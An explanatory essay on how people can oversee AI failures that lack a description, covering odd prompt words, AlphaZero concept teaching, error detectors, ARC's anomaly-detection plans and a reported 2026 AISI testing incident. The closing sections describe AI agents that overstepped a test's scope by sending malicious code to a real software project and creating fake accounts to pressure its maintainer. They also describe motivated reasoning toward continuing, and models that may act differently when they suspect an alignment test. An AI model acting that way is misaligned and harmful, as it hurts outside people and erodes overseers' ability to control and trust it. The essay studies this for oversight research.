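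They call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, an ordinary human word with an effect on models that people would not guess from its meaning. Some people might guess this one, since a "lack answer" could be one that lacks detail, but other words are harder to predict. In a later experiment, asking for a "statement" answer reduced the average to 7.0 sentences, while asking for a "record" answer left it at 42.8. Even "accurate", one of the neutral starting words, shortened answers from 787 words to 597. The effect of "lack" may therefore have more to do with how Gemma responds to odd requests than with what the invented word meant to it.

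Once someone has found such a word, the behavior is easy to describe in human language, because anyone can check whether a prompt asks for a "lack answer". It is harder to predict which other words will have the same effect. Their dictionary meanings do not separate "statement" from "record", so the researchers had to try each one.

Machine-only synonyms are also a problem for models that verify descriptions. Gemma and Gemini, both from Google, responded to "lack" in a way that its ordinary meaning does not explain. One model might write a description of a failure mode using such a word, and a second might confirm it, but a person might still apply the description to different inputs. Beesetty's two judge models similarly agreed with each other about "Collapse" more than either agreed with people.

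### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

They represented each concept as a list of numbers, v, that measures how strongly the concept is present in AlphaZero's activations. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse sequences that it had considered. They looked for a v, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that

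v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

where z⁺ₜ is the activation after move t of the preferred sequence and z⁻ₜ is the activation at the same point in a worse one. The concept should therefore be at least as strong throughout the plan that AlphaZero chose. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

Many of the results were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them:

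- **Late learning.** They searched only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of different strength preferred different moves, since the ideas behind those moves had probably emerged late in training.
- **Teachability.** They collected other positions that fit each concept and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero, which had chosen the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. They then tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
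- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in the activations for human games, then from patterns in those for AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the smaller error, which removed 27.1% of those remaining.

The novelty test shows that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, but some player may still have thought of it before.

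Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts. They solved about four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
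| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but with this many gains and losses, the usual formula gives at least 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be luck, though the evidence is weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

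For one concept, a player found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four puzzles. In one of them, the player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the player had chosen. The pawn move weakened the defense of Black's king, which later made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The player called another of AlphaZero's plans for this concept "not natural", but then found its move in two of four new puzzles.

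A single result like this is weak evidence. A player who had a 25% chance on every puzzle and learned nothing would still go from 0 of 4 to at least 2 of 4 about 8% of the time. The overall rise is more convincing, but it may not come entirely from learning the concepts. All four players saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the solutions may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as a failure.

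The study involved four of the best players in the world, in a game where a stronger program can supply the right answer to every puzzle. Less expert people might learn nothing from the same examples, and a doctor learning a medical model's concepts might wait months to find out whether a judgment was right. The filters also favored teachable concepts, so the results don't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Such lessons also wouldn't help with image features too faint to see.

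### Whether a concept learned from examples is described

The player who improved could apply a concept from AlphaZero, but nobody had put it into words for the player, so by the definition used here it was learned without being described. The researchers later described it as using weaknesses in the opponent's position to pursue long-term and defensive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. They warn that this description may not capture the concept, and say it is unclear exactly what the puzzles have in common. They also note that any description in existing words will make a new concept sound like old ones.

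A concept that is easy to state is not always easy to learn. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, also discusses a concept that one player apparently failed to learn. The concept was gaining space on the board even if it meant having fewer pieces or pawns, which is simpler to explain than the concept the other player seemed to learn.

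A name and a set of examples could serve as a description if people who studied the examples sorted new cases the same way. The chess study did not test this. The players had to find good moves, which they could do without noticing that two positions involved the same concept, and they mostly studied different concepts, which left little opportunity to compare players. An overseer needs to recognize when a new input belongs with the earlier failures. To test that, researchers could show one group examples of a model's errors, give another group a written description of those errors, and compare how well each group predicts errors on new inputs.

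Examples may not be enough to fix the meaning of a new word. The students in the study by Johnson and colleagues often described the same images differently. If they had coined a word for those images instead, they could all have used it without noticing that they meant different things.

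## Oversight when no description is available

If people can neither describe a failure nor learn to recognize it from examples, an overseer may seem to have no defense against it. As an argument, the worry runs:

1. Overseers can guard only against failures that they can anticipate.
2. To anticipate a failure, they need a description that they can apply to new inputs.
3. Some failures have no such description.
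4. So some failures escape oversight.

The first two premises are much weaker than the third, which is hard to deny. People cannot see the faint patterns that make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, or tell which number sequences will give a model trained on them a preference for owls. Nobody knows how many everyday errors are like this, but the argument requires only a few.

### Catching errors one at a time

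An overseer can catch a failure that nobody predicted. In July 2026 the security team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes the transfers to AI agents that had been acting against real people and organizations. The team had no description of this failure in advance, only an idea of what normal traffic looked like. But the activity had begun three days before the team noticed it, according to the technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

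An *error detector* is meant to act sooner, before anyone relies on an answer. It gives each input x a confidence score g(x), and the overseer chooses a threshold τ:

- if g(x) ≥ τ, the system gives the model's answer
- if g(x) < τ, the system *abstains*, and a person or another system takes over

The simplest score is the probability that the model gives to its own top answer. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) cites earlier research in which this was still the best score across many datasets and networks.

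Suppose the stop-sign software again misses 100 signs in 1,000 photographs, and the engineer sets aside the photographs on which it is least confident:

| Photographs set aside | Misses among them | Misses left | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 93.3% |
| 200 | 60 | 40 | 95.0% |
| 300 | 70 | 30 | 95.7% |
| 500 | 80 | 20 | 96.0% |

Setting aside the fifth of the photographs on which the software is least confident raises accuracy to 95%, compared with about 90% if they are chosen at random. The engineer doesn't need to know what those photographs have in common. But the gains shrink quickly, from 40 misses in the first 100 photographs set aside to only 10 in the last 200. Somebody also has to look at every photograph set aside, including those the software got right, which make up 420 of the 500 in the last row.

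The software made the 20 remaining misses with high confidence, and abstention does little to prevent such errors. The network that misclassified the panda as a gibbon assigned that label near-total confidence. Asking a model the same question again would not expose the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce confident errors by using details that people can name. Their method, ORCA, gives every class a list of K visual concepts, such as "humps on back" for a camel. It uses CLIP to rank the concepts of all the classes by how well they match the image, and keeps the top K. The predicted class is the one with the most concepts among these, and the confidence is

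g(x) = (number of the top K concepts that belong to the predicted class) / K

If nine of ORCA's top ten concepts belong to "ship", its confidence is 0.9. In one photograph of a ship, a road led the ordinary method to answer "automobile" with high confidence. ORCA's confidence was lower because its top concepts included both "four wheels", for automobiles, and "trailer", for trucks. A second version of ORCA gives more weight to the highest-ranked concepts.

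The table compares the two scores at the threshold that accepts 95% of the correct answers. The ORCA rows show whichever version caught more errors, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Images | Confidence score | Accuracy without abstaining | Errors caught | Accuracy on accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (objects) | Probability of the top answer | 58.4% | 27.1% | 64.6% |
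| ImageNet (objects) | ORCA | 63.0% | 30.8% | 70.1% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | Probability of the top answer | 41.1% | 19.8% | 45.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | ORCA | 50.0% | 28.7% | 57.1% |

Even with ORCA, about 70% of the errors went undetected. Much of its advantage in the last column comes from classifying the images more accurately. The concepts can help a person guess why the model got one image wrong, but they don't describe a failure region. The score without concepts also caught most of the errors that ORCA did. The researchers used a small, old version of CLIP with no training on these tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

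Some safeguards work without detecting a failure. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. A model with no route to the internet cannot attack anyone through it, whatever the cause of its behavior. But most useful work requires some access to the outside world.

The first premise is therefore true only of failures that give no sign in time and that no barrier contains.

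### Marking out a region without a sentence

Failures can sometimes be anticipated without a description, because a predictor trained on a model's past errors can estimate how likely the model is to fail on a new input before it answers. The engineer can treat "photographs that the predictor scores above 0.5" like any other group and calculate its failure rate and coverage, even if nobody can say what the photographs share. In the study of general scales by Zhou and colleagues, on familiar tasks, the Llama model that predicted success from the text alone did about as well as predictions based on the readable ratings.

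Such a predictor needs examples of the failure to learn from, but overseers worry most about failures that have not happened yet. An *anomaly detector* instead learns what normal cases look like and flags whatever differs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors applied to a model's internal features. They worked well on some tasks but not on others.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more ambitious plan, in which software finds an explanation of the model's normal behavior and no person has to read it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal proposal from late 2022, gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a diamond vault will show. Normally the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is going to swap the diamond for a fake between two frames of video,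 the model may predict exactly the same picture. The prediction then gives no warning of the theft, even though the model makes it for a different reason.

The plan has four steps:

1. Collect inputs on which the behavior is known to be fine.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's weights produce the behavior on those inputs.
3. When a new input produces the same behavior, check whether the explanation still accounts for it.
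4. If it does not, flag the input.

Let f(x) measure the behavior, and let f̄ be its average over the normal inputs. For a new input x*, the program calculates how much of f(x*) − f̄ comes from the sources that make f vary on normal inputs. As a toy example, suppose that f(x) = a(x) + b(x), where a and b are two quantities inside the model. On normal inputs, a varies between −3 and 3 while b stays close to 0. A new input gives f = 2, which is an ordinary value, so the output alone would not look unusual. But a is 0 and b is 2, so the usual source of variation accounts for none of the output, and the program would flag the input. The problem is far harder in real networks, which are not simple sums.

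In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, the Alignment Research Center says it wants a mathematical kind of explanation instead of one in natural language. Such an explanation can be as long and unreadable as it needs to be, because only a computer applies it. An overseer might then learn that a model did something for an unusual reason without learning what the reason was.

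This could help with hidden triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters that could identify a model's secret topic but not the digits that triggered it. The Alignment Research Center expects recognizing a trigger when it appears in an input to be much easier than working it out from the model in advance.

The approach would miss some failures even if it worked perfectly. Suppose a stop-sign detector misses signs in snow because of the same calculation it uses everywhere else. Those misses have a normal cause, so the approach would not flag them. It would also flag harmless behavior that had an unusual cause.

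ARC is still far from building such a system. Its 2022 proposal listed three problems: defining what counts as an explanation, using explanations to spot anomalies, and finding explanations for real models. ARC acknowledged that the last might be impossible. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a turn to the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. Random testing is bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a million, a tester who tries 100,000 inputs has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure.

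*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains how the new goal might lead to safer models. Software would detect structure as training adds it to the model, and use that structure to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. They would need a description of the inputs the model will face, but no example or description of the failure itself.

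So far the results concern networks much simpler than trained ones. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports more accurate estimates than sampling gives for wide networks with random weights, without running the networks. Hilton calls this part of the "base case" and expects extending it to trained networks to be much more difficult.

ARC had also conjectured that such estimates can always beat sampling by a certain margin. With random sampling, the expected squared error after n samples is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the outputs. Adding this up for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives an infinite total, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some estimate based on the structure of the computation always has a finite total. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, found such estimates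 for several mathematical structures. But on December 4 they reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute ARC's weaker principle that some estimate of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling.

For now, the case against the second premise depends on ordinary trained predictors, which need past failures to learn from.

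### What only words can do

An engineer with a good predictor of the model's failures but no description of them could still send risky photographs to a person, though other parts of the job would become harder.

Rules on use are one example of oversight that is harder without a description. A company that knows its cars fail in snow can decide not to launch them in snowy cities before taking any photographs there, but a predictor can score only inputs that already exist. A rule could refer to the predictor's score, as in "stop when the score passes 0.5", but retraining the predictor would change the rule's meaning.

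Warnings to users have the same problem. A driver who remembers that the car may miss signs in snow can plan a journey accordingly, but a warning light connected to a predictor can only come on once the car is already in trouble. Descriptions are not foolproof either, since users in the study by Stringham and colleagues applied true ones too widely.

Outsiders also need a failure described in words so they can argue with the developer about it. Waymo's recall filing described cars that set off while a school bus's red lights were still flashing, and anyone standing at a bus stop can check whether that still happens. If the filing had instead reported that a company program gave certain scenes a high risk score, a parent or a judge could not have checked the claim without the program and the recordings.

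Developers can retrain a model on whatever inputs an error detector flags without describing the errors, and adversarial training fixes many errors that nobody can describe. But a description lets developers look for examples they don't yet have. The phrase "bicycle partially occluded by a person" was enough for Zhang and colleagues to find suitable training images and improve an object detector.

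The most serious loss is probably the grounds for trusting a predictor on new kinds of input. The Llama predictor declined more on unfamiliar benchmarks than the readable ratings did. A description also lets people reason about new inputs. If snow causes misses in Sweden because it covers the signs, it will probably do so in Canada, but an engineer who has only a score would have to collect labeled errors in Canada to find out. Such reasoning is unreliable when the description is false, as many of the students' descriptions were in the study by Johnson and colleagues.

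Researchers disagree about whether oversight can do without explanations. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev argue that AI in high-risk settings cannot be trustworthy without explanations that are guaranteed to be sound, and that the best-known methods don't provide this guarantee. Sarkar, in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, thinks that explanations may never catch up with the complexity of models, but that this matters less than it seems because a model can be useful even when the explanation of it is wrong. ARC's plan depends entirely on explanations but doesn't require anyone to be able to read them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and toward solving safety problems directly.

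Sarkar seems right that a score can be enough to catch errors. That view is harder to extend to a regulator who has to justify a ban, or to a company deciding where to launch, because they have to give reasons to other people, often before the relevant inputs exist.

### A description that failed its test

Even a false description can be useful if someone tests it. After the July incident, AISI investigators tested an obvious explanation for it.

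The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the models' usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, but the attack failed.

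In its written reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. AISI's first report, which Willison quotes, did not settle how far the model had recognized them as real. This suggested a simple description of the failure, that the model attacks real people when it has not realized they are real.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by replaying the incident. During long tasks, the model's work so far is regularly condensed into a summary, from which it continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and replaced wording that misleadingly suggested a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5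 continued from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access supplied the responses to its actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked the model directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test, but it carried on attacking just as often as before. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs. The true rate could be as low as about 86%, so the additions might have had a small effect, but not a large one. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the count to 3 of 25 runs.

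This rules out telling models which people are real as a way to stop the attacks, which AISI might have tried if it had accepted the first description. The replay suggests that an explicit prohibition works much better, though still not well enough to replace secure test environments. It also rules out letting a model proceed because it gives sensible answers about whether an action would be harmful, since Mythos 5 gave the right answers and attacked anyway.

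The investigators would have learned much less from a description that no test could have rejected. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They argue that researchers should test every explanation against meaningful alternatives. The AISI team could do this easily because they could write the suspected cause into a summary. Researchers can also test a cause that has no name, for example by adding a vector to a model's activations, but they first have to find it and need access to the model's internals.

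The failed description also led to a more specific one. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help complete the task. Anthropic found what it calls "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in similar incidents of its own.

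These labels describe how the model fails, not which tasks will trigger the failure. The evidence for a motive is also indirect, because the investigators had little information about the model's training and relied heavily on its written reasoning. They could not verify that this reasoning was faithful, although they say they could not have understood the incident without it. Investigators could test the new description, "motivated reasoning", by giving the model a task that is easier to complete if the people involved are real. If the description is right, the model's bad arguments should then favor the conclusion that they are real.

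A plainer description of the inputs may be more useful to an overseer. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of the runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because it wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models more often suspected a test of their alignment, so their low rates may not hold elsewhere. The researchers didn't include challenges without earlier failures, so it is unknown how much those failures contributed. But an overseer can recognize "a hacking task on which earlier attempts have failed" in advance, and can keep Mythos 5 away from such tasks, or off the internet during them, without knowing why it attacks.
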